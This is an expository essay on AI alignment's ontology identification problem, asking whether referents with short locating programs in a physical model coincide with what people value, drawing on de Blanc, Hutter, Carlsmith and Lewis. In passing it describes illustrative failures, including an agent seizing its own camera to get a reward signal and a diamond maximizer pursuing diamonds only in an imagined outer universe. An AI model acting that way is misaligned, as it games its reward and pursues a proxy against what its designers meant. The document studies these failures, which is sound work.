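# Whether what is cheap to locate in a physical model is what an agent should value

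## Why an agent must find what it values inside a physical model

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A utility function expresses the agent's goal by assigning a number to each possible state of the world. But the agent has only a model of the world to work with, so in practice the function is defined over the states and objects in that model, which are called its ontology. The ontology of a model of physics may contain only particles or fields and the laws that govern them, while the goal concerns diamonds, people, or somebody's happiness. The agent therefore needs a way to identify what it values in the model. One proposal is to consider every computable way of picking things out of the model and favour those with the shortest descriptions. Whether this rule would pick out the things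 people care about is an open question.

### The diamond maximizer

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives the standard illustration. Programmers want a machine with unlimited computing power to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. They choose diamond because it seems to have a precise definition, which is carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know chemistry but no nuclear physics, and restrict the machine to models in which everything is made of classical atoms. The machine can then count the diamond atoms directly in any future it considers.

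Then the machine's instruments pick up evidence of nuclei and quantum effects. The commonsense response is to conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and to keep counting them. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and has no formula for it. But the machine's hypotheses contain only classical atoms, so the simplest one that fits the new data is an enormous computer, built of such atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the machine's camera. The machine's goal then covers only diamond outside the simulation, in the imagined universe that houses the computer, so the machine tries to increase that and gives ordinary diamonds no value.

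Writing quantum fields into the goal would only postpone the problem, since physicists have known about them for less than a century and may yet find something more fundamental. The problem can also arise without new physics. A realistic agent would model an aeroplane as wings when it does aerodynamics and as atoms when it does chemistry, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it revised its theory of matter. Rebinding the goal also requires decisions that weren't needed before. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and a rule written before the discovery of neutrons doesn't settle whether it counts.

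*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) first stated the difficulty formally. Its example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a given temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but if the agent switches to a quantum model, that model may contain no atoms. The goal would then have no definite meaning, and the agent could not plan until the goal was redefined in the new ontology. This is called an ontological crisis.

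De Blanc's remedy is to translate states of the new ontology O₁ into states of the old ontology O₀, on which the agent's utility function U is defined. A map φ takes each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over states of O₀, and the agent values a new state s at the expected value of U under φ(s). To choose φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second map from O₀ to O₁ and looks for the pair under which each model best simulates the other. This involves translating a state from one model into the other, predicting the effect of an action there, translating the result back and comparing it with the first model's own prediction. The search minimises the total mismatch in predicted states and sensations.

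In the test case, an agent believes that a corridor has four cells, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The corridor turns out to have five cells. In the best of ten runs, the search matched the new ends to the old ends and split the middle cell about evenly between the two old interior cells, so the right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other cell got 0. This is the sensible result, but the corridors differ by only one cell, and the agent's sensors and movements stayed the same. The test therefore gives little reason to expect the same success when one model has atoms and the other has fields. De Blanc also calls the method ad hoc and says that it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies.

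De Blanc rejects defining the agent's goal on its own sensations as a way to avoid these problems. Sensations survive any change of theory, but a reward signal is only a proxy for changes in the world. It usually accompanies the valued thing, but an agent can get it without the valued thing. For example, an agent that wants pictures of diamonds can take over its own camera instead of finding diamonds.

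### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem*, an essay on what human values are about, argues that people are in a similar position. Human values are mostly functions of latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which a model infers from the senses and does not observe directly. People still want the actual world to be a certain way. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago hopes that the friend is living happily, and a comforting false belief would not satisfy that hope, even though the truth may never come out. But the hope is not about a complete physical state either, since people had values long before anyone had heard of a quantum field. So values concern the real world, but people frame them in terms of a model that may be wrong about what the world contains.

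If a person values the happiness of ghosts, perhaps no arrangement of matter corresponds to what they value. "Tree", by contrast, names a pattern that recurs in many places, so examining one tree gives information about others, and an alien with a very different model of the world could discover the same pattern. The pointers problem is to say which functions of which physical variables, if any, correspond to a given latent variable, and what "correspond" means. The referent of a word or a goal is the thing in the world that it actually picks out.

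The essay's main example shows what happens without an answer. A machine shows people pictures from various possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give a lower rank to worlds where they notice mass graves, but most killings don't appear in the pictures, and the machine infers that people prefer mass killing to stay out of the news. Calling this a mistake presupposes that the people's preference was about something beyond the pictures.

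A commenter on Arbital's page objects that the problem is an artifact of the diamond example, since nobody seriously proposes to write a definition of diamond into a fixed model of physics. The commenter argues that a system that learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same mechanism to revise the referent when its model of physics changed, but grants that getting agents to care about things in the world remains a real problem. The objection is right about fixed definitions, but a learning mechanism still needs a rule for selecting one referent among all those that fit the same experience. A preference for short descriptions is one candidate.

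### Description length and the universal prior

The description length of a thing x, written K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has a very small K because one line of code can print it, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs about a million bits. The conditional description length K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. For example, the negative of a photograph takes only a few bits to describe given the photograph, however intricate the scene.

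The universal prior gives each program of length L a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, so ten extra bits cut a program's weight by a factor of about a thousand. In *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger 2014), the weight m(x) of a thing is the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over all the programs that output it, and m(x|y) is the same sum when every program has y as an extra input. The shortest program, of length K(x), contributes so much to the sum that m(x) is roughly 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾.

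Each extra bit halves the weight because, if someone wrote a computer program by tossing a coin, any particular program of L bits would turn up with probability 2⁻ᴸ. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* derives the preference for simplicity from this picture by assuming that the universe's code is random, rather than its history. Histories with short codes are then more likely. Description lengths depend on the choice of programming language, and no algorithm can compute them exactly.

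### World programs and locating programs

A short program for the whole world is of little use without directions for finding things in it. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, illustrates this with an absurd theory of everything, a tiny program that prints the natural numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). Every finite pattern occurs somewhere in the resulting string, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. The theory is very short but useless, because specifying where our universe lies in the string takes about as many bits as writing out the universe.

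Hutter therefore splits a theory into two programs. The first, a world program q, generates a universe, and the second, a locating program s, extracts from it what a given observer sees. He selects the pair with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s) among those that reproduce all the observer's past observations. *Summary of UDASSA*, a related informal note, conjectures that programs with these two parts contribute most of the weight of observers like us. However, the shortest program for a given output may not divide cleanly into a world program and a locating program.

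Hutter wanted to predict observations, but the construction also works for things other than observers. With the world program w fixed, the information needed to locate a thing x is K(x|w), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x given w. This can be much shorter than a direct description of x. Leuenberger compares a brain state assembled at random with human characteristics to the brain state of a person who really lived. The random state might take something like a petabyte to describe. The real one has a description orders of magnitude shorter, consisting of the laws of physics and directions for extracting that state from the history they generate.

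The diamond maximizer compares futures, so its goal requires more than directions to a single object. Its locating program has to take any history that the world program might produce and return the amount of diamond in it. This raises the problem from the ontological crisis in a sharper form, because many locating programs agree with the old goal on every past case. One counts six-proton nuclei with the right four neighbours. Another does the same until some date next century and counts graphite from then on. Hutter observes that every physical theory has rivals of this kind, which match it on the past and differ from it in some later year. Although both programs fit the past cases, the agent can still choose between them by length, since the date and the exception add bits. If they add twenty, the program with the exception gets about a millionth of the first program's weight.

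Several formal proposals already use description length to address questions of value. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld 2015) considers how to identify a physical structure's preferences when the world is only a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a structure has utility function u is proportional to P(structure | u) × P(u). The first factor is high if the structure is good at promoting u, and the prior P(u) falls as u gets more complicated. The prior is needed because one can invent a utility function that any given structure satisfies just by being as it is, and such functions tend to be long. Leuenberger uses description length to weight the utilities of different mind-states. From the standpoint of mind-state a, the utility of mind-state b gets a weight of roughly 2 to the power −K(b|a), where K(b|a)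 is the length of the shortest description of b given a.

Leake and Persson's *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal* contains the most literal search for referents. It describes a scheme for giving an AI a goal in purely mathematical terms. The goal refers to particular files on particular computers, so the scheme has to locate those files inside a simulated quantum universe. It samples pairs of programs, giving simpler pairs more weight. One program extracts the file from a state of the world, and the other rebuilds the state with a different file in its place. Searches for different files can share background information, such as how a certain laptop's memory sits in the physics, and the scheme counts the complexity of that information only once.

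All of this applies ideas from the theory of prediction, and that needs some defence. A predictor that starts from the universal prior will converge on correct predictions even if an adversary chose the program behind the data, because its mistakes eventually show up as failed predictions. But an agent that has settled on the wrong referent for "diamond" can predict every observation perfectly and go on making the wrong thing. So the case for short locating programs has to rest on the claim that they tend to pick out the kind of thing people meant. Arbital describes a hope of this sort, that in a rich enough language the simplest model that predicts well would already contain diamond as one of its categories, and the agent would only have to look it up.

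### Three claims

The hope runs together several ideas. One is that of a natural abstraction, a high-level summary that many different learners in the same world would be expected to form, as with the alien and the tree. (*Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which such summaries survive a change of theory.) With that term in hand, the hope separates into three claims:

1. What is cheap to locate is natural.
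2. What is natural is cheap to locate.
3. What is natural is what people value.

Several candidate referents may fit a goal's past use equally well. If the ones that are easy to locate in the physical model are natural, and the natural ones are what people value, then an agent that settles on an easily located referent settles on a valued one. This argument needs both premises. If easily located things need not be natural, the agent may settle on a quirk of the physics that has accompanied diamonds so far but that no chemist would think to name. The second premise can fail too, since hydrogen is a clearly natural category and nobody wants a universe full of it.

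A loose correlation would not be enough for either premise. Each additional bit of description length halves a candidate's weight, so a single exception with a description twenty bits shorter than the intended referent's would outweigh that referent by about a million to one.

That argument doesn't depend on the claim that natural things can be located with short programs, but the claim matters for whether the agent leaves out things people value. Friendship may well be a natural abstraction, one that any careful observer of human beings would arrive at, and still take a long program to locate in a model made of fields. An agent that favors shorter programs could then pass over friendship for something else people value, such as company, even if everything it pursued were worth having. This can be ruled out only if natural things have short programs and the converse of the third claim also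 holds, so that whatever people value is natural. The happiness of ghosts already makes that converse doubtful.

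## What it costs to locate an object

A program can find the Sun in a model of physics by its address, such as a set of coordinates or a distance and direction from a landmark. It can also describe what a star is, search the model for everything that fits, and pick one of the matches by number. An object's locating cost is K(x|w), the length of the shortest program that finds it, so in practice the cost is set by whichever method gives the shorter program. The two methods can rank the same objects differently by program length.

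### Addresses and descriptions

The description route needs a detector, a program that runs through the history that the world program w generates and lists everything that passes some test. If the object is number n on the list, this route takes about K(detector) + log₂ n bits, plus a few more to mark where n ends.

This is an instance of what *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) calls a two-part description. The first part describes a finite set A that contains the object x, which takes K(A) bits. The second part gives the position of x in an ordered list of A's members, which takes log₂ #A bits, where #A is the number of members. The paper's example is a coin that lands on one side twice as often as on the other. One can record 1,000 tosses by stating the number of heads and then the position of the actual sequence among all sequences with that many heads.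 This takes roughly 920 bits, compared with 1,000 for writing out the tosses.

A two-part description is still a description, so (up to a small constant) it can't be shorter than K(x). It can be much longer if A is a poor choice. Adding k bits to a detector shortens the whole description only if it cuts the number of matches by a factor of more than 2ᵏ. Andrei Kolmogorov, after whom K is named, studied this trade-off in a 1974 talk. For each k, he asked how small a set containing x could be described by a program of at most k bits. At one extreme, the set contains only x and the index needs no bits. An address is at the other extreme, where the detector accepts every cell of space and time and the index alone has to identify x.

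Program length doesn't account for running time. A program that searches all of history for stars may be short, but running it would take an enormous amount of computation. Semenov and colleagues mention an example from 1979, the largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1. That phrase fully identifies the number, but finding it means factoring a 41-digit number. For an agent with limited computing power, the relevant quantity would be the length of the shortest program that locates the object within a given number of steps. Some objects with short descriptions would then need long programs.

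### Cosmic addresses

*UDASSA*, a set of informal notes on a theory that weights moments of experience by their description length, suggests building an address by repeated halving, with each bit selecting half of the remaining region. The observable universe has a radius of about 46.5 billion light-years and a volume of about 3.6 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres. It is 13.8 billion years old, or about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds. Selecting one cubic metre takes log₂(3.6 × 10⁸⁰), or 267.6 bits, and selecting one second takes log₂(4.4 × 10¹⁷), or 58.6 bits, so the address is about 326 bits long. The finest scales that physicists usually consider are the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, and the Planck time, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Narrowing the address to a single Planck volume adds 347 bits and narrowing it to a single Planck time adds 144, for a total of about 817.

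Most objects don't need to be located that precisely. Specifying a location anywhere inside an object that fills V cubic metres for T seconds takes about 326 − log₂ V − log₂ T bits. Doubling the object's volume or lifespan reduces this by one bit, so an object that lasts a century takes about 32 fewer bits to locate than one of the same volume that lasts a second.

Having many copies of an object also shortens the address needed to locate one, as long as any copy will do. If N copies are spread evenly through space, an address N times as coarse will still locate one, which saves log₂ N bits, or about 33 bits for ten billion copies. Christiano's *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011) applies this to a simulated mind running on a computer two atoms thick. Splitting the computer into two layers, each one atom thick, doubles the number of copies but makes each harder to specify, and the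 two effects cancel. The formula gives the same result, since halving the size adds one bit and doubling the number removes one.

A person takes up about 0.07 cubic metres for at most a century or so, so their address is just under 300 bits long. The Sun has a volume of 1.4 × 10²⁷ cubic metres and has existed for 4.6 billion years, so its address is just under 180 bits long. The Sun's address is about 120 bits shorter, with about 94 bits of the difference due to its size and the rest to its age. Since each extra bit halves an object's weight, the Sun would get about 10³⁶ times the weight of the person.

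The absolute figures are too low. The observable universe is the region around a particular observer, so an address inside it omits the bits needed to specify the observer's rough position. The whole universe may be vastly larger, and each doubling of its volume adds another bit. Space also has no built-in origin or axes. The *UDASSA* notes raise the possibility of using the place where the big bang started, but in standard cosmology it happened everywhere at once. A program would have to construct its coordinates from something in the model. This would take about the same number of bits for every object, so it makes little difference when comparing two addresses.

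Locating a person takes about 271 bits when the search covers the observable universe, but only about 36 when it covers the space within a kilometre of a known landmark. Using the landmark therefore shortens the program if the landmark itself can be found in fewer than about 235 bits. Halving the distance saves three more bits, because the volume to search falls by a factor of eight. A commenter on *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* suggests pointing to someone as the nearest person to an easily described object, such as a supermassive black hole. The most massive black hole in the region would be a good choice, since only one object fits that description and the program needs no index to pick it out.

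Quantum mechanics may add far more to the length of a locating program. Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, assumes that the wavefunction, the mathematical object that describes a quantum system, never collapses to a single outcome. The wavefunction of the universe then contains a great many histories, including one where the Earth forms here and one where it forms a metre further north. Tegmark argues that the whole collection has a very short description, while any single history takes an enormous amount of information to specify. If the world program generates the whole collection, the locating program for an individual object has to select a history first, but if it generates only one history, the random outcomes are already in w. The length of an object's locating program therefore depends partly on how one divides the description between the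 two programs. Most of the information needed to select a history is the same for the Sun and a person living under it, but the person requires more, since the Sun appears in many histories in which that person was never born.

### Why a theory should include the observer's location

Hutter argues for counting the information needed to locate an object. A young child believes it is the centre of the world, then learns that it is one person among billions, on one of eight planets, around one of a vast number of stars. Each step improved the theory but left a question it could not answer, such as why we are on this planet and not another. Hutter argues that if this process goes far enough, the theory stops predicting anything. For example, one cosmological proposal has infinitely many universes with different physical constants. It includes a universe like ours, but it doesn't predict the constants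 we will measure until someone specifies which universe is ours.

This is why Hutter counts the locating program towards a theory's length. For ordinary astronomy, it adds little. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed. If the program sorts them by date of formation, the Sun's index takes about 75 bits. Selecting the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and selecting one person from seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits. Hutter's rough guess for a program that simulates known physics is 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, so a theory with a huge universe can justify its size by simplifying the laws very slightly. A theory that contains every computable universe has no such advantage, because locating ours takes as many bits as the theory saves, as it did for the program that prints every number.

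This is a sound argument about prediction. The observer's past data determine what the locating program must output, and a theory that leaves out the location hasn't yet accounted for those data. But the 111 bits cover only the indexes. The program must also recognise stars, planets and people in a model made of fields, and Hutter's definition of the locating program includes the observer's orientation and powers of perception. This extra code could easily take more bits than the indexes.

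### A star against a person

On Hutter's figures, a person could take fewer bits to locate than the Sun, because there have been far fewer people than stars. A detector that found human beings directly, without going through stars and planets, would list the roughly 100 billion who have ever lived, and an index into that list takes about 37 bits. The Sun's index takes 75. The person therefore takes fewer bits in total if the detector for people is less than 38 bits longer than the detector for stars. If only one thing in the universe passed the test for being an observer, it would need no index, and that limit would rise to 75 bits.

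The Sun's address specifies only a point inside the Sun, and that point is also inside an atom, the solar system and the Milky Way. The program therefore also needs a rule for how far the object extends. If that rule is a star detector, the program can pick out the Sun with a 75-bit index instead of the 180-bit address. Using the address makes the program shorter only if some general rule, such as taking the whole connected lump of matter, can replace the detector. That rule might work tolerably well for a star, but for a person it would include their clothes and quite possibly the floor they are standing on.

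Even so, 38 bits is less than five characters of ordinary text, and a test for human beings looks much harder to write in the language of physics than a test for large, hot balls of gas. The Sun is the nearest star to everyone who has ever lived, so any program that finds a person will find the Sun once someone adds an instruction to go to the nearest star. The shortest program that finds a person can therefore be shorter than the shortest one that finds the Sun by at most the length of that instruction. Extending a program that finds the Sun so that it finds a particular person requires a way to pick out a planet, a test for people and an index, which together are probably a good deal longer. So the Sun probably takes fewer bits to locate than a person, though the reverse is possible.

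### One instance or the whole type

A program that picks out all electrons needs only a detector. To pick out one particular electron, it also needs an index among the roughly 10⁸⁰ in the observable universe, which takes about 266 bits. Specifying the type therefore takes fewer bits than specifying nearly any one of its instances.

Tegmark's general reason is that selecting one member of a collection destroys the symmetry that made the whole collection easy to describe. The set of all real numbers between 0 and 1 has a very short description, but a number drawn at random from it has infinitely many digits and no pattern, so no finite program can produce it exactly. Similarly, Hutter's tiny program prints all the whole numbers, but a typical whole number n takes about log₂ n bits to specify, as Tegmark points out in his later *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*

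Some human values concern types and others concern instances. The diamond maximizer's goal covers all diamond. A mother wants her own son to be well, not whichever boy is easiest to find. A program that locates her son by listing human beings and giving his number is about 37 bits longer than one that accepts everyone on the list. The universal prior therefore gives "all human beings" roughly 100 billion times the weight of "this human being", and an agent that had seen only cases where the two agree would very strongly favour the first. Evidence from cases where they differ could correct this, and so could a convenient landmark. An agent that could refer to its own position without using any bits could locate a person a kilometre away in about 36 bits. But the locating cost is defined given only the world program, which doesn't specify where the agent is.

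### Gerrymandered objects

A gerrymandered object is an arbitrary grouping with no shared structure, such as a desk together with the Eiffel Tower. No short test accepts both parts and rejects everything else, so a program has to locate each part separately. The *UDASSA* notes say that specifying two locations should double the length of the program and therefore square its weight. If each address takes about 300 bits, the pair would take about 600 bits.

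Doubling overstates the bits needed to locate both parts when they are near each other. The second part should add only the bits needed to locate it given the first. Once a program has found the Eiffel Tower, it has found the Earth, whose surface covers about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Selecting the square metre where the desk stands takes another 49 bits, plus the bits needed to specify the date and the extent of the desk. Those 49 bits alone still reduce the weight by a factor of more than 500 trillion. Counting only the additional bits also explains why a person's life doesn't count as a gerrymandered collection of moments. A program can find one moment and follow the body from there. According to the notes, this should take fewer bits than finding every moment separately.

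If the members of a grouping are chosen arbitrarily, the program needs a lookup table. An arbitrary selection from 1,000 desks takes about 1,000 bits, because the program has to record whether each desk is in or out. Reassigning 1,000 labels arbitrarily among the same 1,000 things takes log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530 bits, because there are 1,000! ways to do it. Moving every label one place along the list would take only a few bits, since a short rule generates the whole table. The long table is needed only when no short rule produces the grouping, so even a very strange-looking grouping can take few bits to specify.

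### Rooms, signs and quarks

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined what happens if these weights determine the probability of being one observer rather than another. In one of his cases, God creates a million identical men called Joe in numbered rooms. Each knows that he is one of the Joes but not which one. Carlsmith supposes, for illustration, that the shortest program for finding a given Joe ends with the room number in binary. His imagined computer reads three symbols, 0, 1 and an end mark, so each additional symbol divides the weight by three. The number 10 is 1010 in binary, three digits longer than 1, so the Joe in room 1 gets 27 times the weight of the Joe in room 10. The number 1,000,000 is 19 binary digits longer than 1, so the Joe in room 1 gets more than a billion times the weight of the Joe in room 1,000,000.

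Carlsmith thinks this is a bad way to form beliefs. Suppose someone wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking. The weights give room 1 a probability of 75 per cent, so a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2 has an expected gain of $5. But if the person accepts the bet at both wakings, they are certain to lose $40 overall.

Carlsmith also considers treating the weights as degrees of concern, which is closer to using them for values, and finds the result no better. The Joe in room 100 would get 1/729 of the concern given to the Joe in room 1, so an agent might give the Joe in room 1 a sweet instead of saving the other Joe's arm. Nothing about either man's suffering would justify this. Carlsmith grants that an infinite world requires unequal weights, because infinitely many equal shares can't add up to one. That is a reason to tolerate some inequality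 among the Joes, but not a reason to rank them this way.

His other examples rely on landmarks. If a copy of *Hamlet* stands on a pedestal beside a library that holds every possible book of a certain length, "the book on the pedestal" is much shorter than any direction to the same text in the library. A commenter on *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* notes that directions to a book in such a library are about as long as the book itself. Some people hope for a similar result about brains that form by chance in empty space and last for a moment. These may vastly outnumber ordinary brains but would be harder to locate. By the same reasoning, a person standing beside an unusually large sign gets more weight than an identical person further away, and could get even more by moving closer to the sign.

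These cases are a serious problem for valuing individuals by their locating cost. The Joes are identical, and they differ in weight only because of their surroundings and how the rooms are numbered. Types don't have this problem, because picking out "all the Joes" doesn't require a room number.

Carlsmith's question about why he isn't a quark concerns types of object. A program written in the language of physics should be able to pick out a quark much more easily than it can pick out an observer, so if short programs determine who one is likely to be, it seems surprising to be a person. Specifying one particular quark takes a long program, because there are so many quarks that its index would be very long. But their number makes up for the small weight of each, and their combined weight is about 2 to the power −K(quark detector). For people, the combined weight is about 2 to the power −K(human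 detector), which is presumably far smaller. Carlsmith admits that rival theories don't explain why anyone is an observer either, and a theory of observers can reasonably start from the fact that there is one. A search for what an agent should value has no such starting point. Unless the evidence about the goal rules out the simple physical types, they start with an enormous advantage, and short definitions from microphysics compete with whatever the programmers meant.

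### Whether anyone can know the shortest program

Carlsmith further objects that nobody knows which locating programs are shortest, so claims about what these weights favour are mostly guesswork. He imagines ten people in a row of rooms. The room numbers are the first ten primes from left to right, the people's hats get larger from right to left, and a pigeon singing a Britney Spears song sits on every second hat. One of the pigeons will later invent artificial general intelligence. The person with the shortest locating program might be the one with the smallest prime, the one with the largest hat or the one nearest that pigeon. Other locating programs are ones nobody would think of. For example, the world program is itself a string of bits, so a locating program could read that string as coordinates and go to the place they indicate. That place would have an extremely short locating program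 for no physical reason.

The objection is right that no algorithm can compute the exact lengths in general. But any working program gives an upper bound, because the shortest program can't be longer than that one. The addresses above, plus the overhead for coordinates and boundaries, are upper bounds of this kind.

Counting also gives a minimum program length for locating most members of a large group. There are fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than m bits, and each can locate only one thing. So fewer than one in a million of the 10⁸⁰ electrons can be located by a program shorter than 245 bits, and fewer than one in a million of the possible reassignments of 1,000 labels by one shorter than 8,500 bits. This is true in every programming language and doesn't depend on knowing any of the programs. Arbitrary groupings therefore nearly always take long programs to locate.

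A third limit applies to objects that are easy to reach from each other. Any program that finds one of the ten people can find another with an added instruction such as "three rooms to the left". The shortest programs for finding each person therefore can't differ in length by more than such an instruction, whatever features they use to pick that person out. Carlsmith's uncertainty about the ten thus concerns only a few bits, though a few bits are enough to produce the 27-fold difference he objects to.

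These limits don't help much in comparing two short detectors for different types. Counting shows that most things take many bits to locate, but the things an agent might take as its goal are the exceptions, and counting doesn't identify them. Changing the programming language can also shift the difference between two detectors' lengths by as many bits as it takes to translate between the languages, and a commenter on *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* complains that such constants are large enough to make the method fit almost any laws of physics. A shift of a few hundred bits would exceed the 120-bit difference between a star and a person, though an arbitrary table of 8,530 bits would still take thousands of bits. When one candidate is another with an exception added, as with diamond and the rule that counts graphite from some future date, there is good reason to expect the version without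 the exception to be shorter. Nobody has written a detector for either friendship or company in the language of physics, and nobody can yet say which would be shorter.

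## Shortest definitions and intended meanings

In the early 1980s, the American philosopher David Lewis proposed that words tend to refer to things with short definitions in the language of physics. He wanted to explain why "tiger" means tiger when many candidate meanings fit everything speakers have said with the word, and he used the length of the definitions to choose among them. Identifying an artificial agent's goal is a problem of the same form, because many locating programs fit everything the agent has learned about that goal.

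### Naturalness as length of definition

Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others. On his view, the perfectly natural ones are the basic properties of physics, and any other property is less natural the longer its shortest definition in terms of them. A rough definition of a hydrogen atom is "an electron and a proton, the first of which orbits the second", and defining the proton in terms of quarks makes it longer. *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2007) quotes Lewis as expecting long definitions for "the moderately elite classes of cats and pencils and puddles", and far longer ones for arbitrary collections.

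*Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) reconstructs the language of these definitions as containing only logical words, such as "and", "not" and "everything", and predicates for perfectly natural properties. The simplest measure of a definition's length is its number of connectives (words such as "and"), but Williams notes that Kolmogorov complexity, K, would also do. A property's naturalness is then nearly the same as the length of its shortest detector, so the claim that what is easy to locate is natural becomes true almost by definition. One can still test whether people mean the properties that have short definitions.

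Naturalness in this sense can also differ from what most people call natural. Lewis wanted things that share a natural property to resemble each other. But Dorr and Hawthorne point out in *Naturalness* that negating a property makes its definition only slightly longer. "Not an electron" has one more symbol than "electron", yet it covers both neutrinos and parliaments. Loosening the link between naturalness and resemblance removes the conflict, but then a short definition is no longer good evidence that the things it covers are alike.

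### Green, grue and swapped names

Something is grue if it is green before some future time t and blue afterwards. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word for a puzzle about predicting the future from the past. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so people's past use of "green" fits both meanings. Physics has no basic word for either. Its definition of green would presumably describe how a surface reflects light, while a definition of grue would need that description, a similar one for blue, and a date. Grue therefore has the longer definition, so on Lewis's rule "green" means green.

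Goodman had already pointed out that the length of a definition depends on which words a language treats as basic. If a language has basic words for grue and for "bleen", which means blue before t and green afterwards, then grue takes one word, and green has to be defined as "grue before t and bleen afterwards". Length therefore favours green only if something else has settled which words are basic.

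Lewis met the same difficulty in his account of the laws of nature, which he took to be the generalisations in the simplest and most informative theory of the world. For any theory T, however complicated, one can invent a predicate F that applies to everything if T is true and to nothing otherwise. The short sentence "Something is F" then expresses all of T. Lewis prevented this by requiring every basic predicate to stand for a perfectly natural property, and the same requirement resolves the problem of grue.

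Hilary Putnam posed a more general problem. Suppose an interpretation of English makes the right sentences true. We can swap two referents, so that "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "the Taj Mahal" refers to Billy, and every sentence will keep its truth value if we adjust the predicates to match. "Runs" would now apply to the Taj Mahal if Billy runs, and to Billy if the Taj Mahal does, so "Billy runs" would still be true exactly when Billy runs. The same method works for any rearrangement of objects. If a correct interpretation only has to make the right sentences true, then nothing makes "Billy" refer to Billy rather than to the Taj Mahal.

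One reason to reject the swapped version is that its only known definition is longer. If the ordinary meaning of "runs" takes n symbols to define, that definition takes at least n + 1, because it consists of the ordinary one plus the swap. Williams accepts this as an effective reply to Putnam but not as a proof, because the swapped meaning might have another definition that is just as short. Symmetries make this possible. For example, the two square roots of −1 play identical roles in the theory of complex numbers, so exchanging them need not make any definition longer.

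Some rearrangements take many more extra bits to specify than others. A random reshuffling of many objects needs a long lookup table, but if a program already locates 10,000 named objects, swapping two of them typically takes only about 26 more bits to pick out the pair, plus a short instruction to exchange them. Even that swap would cut the interpretation's weight by a factor of more than 50 million.

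A case from the history of physics gives Lewis's rule some support. Before relativity, what physicists said about "mass" fitted both rest mass and a quantity that includes kinetic energy. Williams suggests interpreting Newton's "mass" as rest mass, because that is the more physically interesting quantity. But Hartry Field, who devised the example, concluded that Newton's word was indeterminate between the two. Even on Williams's reading, both quantities are close to basic physics, so the case is little evidence about words like "cat" or "pencil".

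### Long definitions for ordinary things

A preference for short definitions might exclude grue and still give ordinary words the wrong meanings. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A word refers to the candidate that best balances fit with usage against shortness of definition.
2. Ordinary kinds, such as tables and shoes, have enormously long definitions in terms of fundamental physics.
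3. For some ordinary words, an unintended property fits usage nearly as well and has a much shorter definition.

If all three premises are true, those words refer to the unintended property. The first premise is Lewis's rule, and the second is hard to deny. Williams admits to having no idea what a microphysical definition of shoes or string would look like.

*Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz 2006) illustrates the result with an invented word. Someone introduces "poiu" to mean anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. The members of the administration form a far more natural class without the number, so the rule might make "poiu" refer to them alone, without anyone knowing. Schwarz considers this absurd, because a sentence that a community uses to communicate one thing can't secretly mean another.

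Dorr and Hawthorne raise a related doubt, though they don't endorse it. If short definitions make properties easy to refer to, then tables, battles and the colour red should be hard to refer to, because their definitions are long, and they don't seem to be. One reply is that these words are vague, so no single property is the exact referent of "table". This reply is less convincing for consciousness, which some philosophers consider easy to refer to even though it plays no role in physics. It also doesn't ensure that "table" has its intended meaning. If many slightly different properties all count as being a table, each of them still has a long definition, and a property outside the group with a shorter definition could be easier to refer to than any of them.

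The third premise is the weakest, because nobody has produced a property that fits the use of "table" nearly as well and has a short definition in physics. How well it would have to fit depends on how one weighs fit against length. Lewis gave no rule for this, but the universal prior supplies one. Suppose an agent learns from labelled examples and treats each label as 99 per cent reliable. Each example that a candidate definition gets wrong then divides its weight by 99 relative to one that gets it right, which is equivalent to making the definition about 6.6 bits longer. A rival that is 1,000 bits shorter could get up to 150 more examples wrong and still have more weight. The objection is most serious for a proxy that has matched the intended referent in every case so far, since the examples then can't offset its shorter definition.

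### An interpretation about numbers

Williams's 2007 argument concerns a whole language at once. Williams concludes that there are possible worlds, called Pythagorean worlds, where people talk and behave as we do but the intended interpretation of their words ranks below one about numbers.

The argument starts from a simple theory of meaning called global descriptivism. On this theory, the correct interpretation of a community's language is the simplest one that makes true all the sentences the community considers too obvious to question. Leon Henkin proved that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true on some interpretation. The objects in that interpretation can be anything, provided there are the right number of them. Williams gives a toy example with two sentences, "something is a dog" and "something is not a dog". If "Fido" refers to 0, "Betsy" refers to 1, and "dog"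 applies only to 0, both sentences are true.

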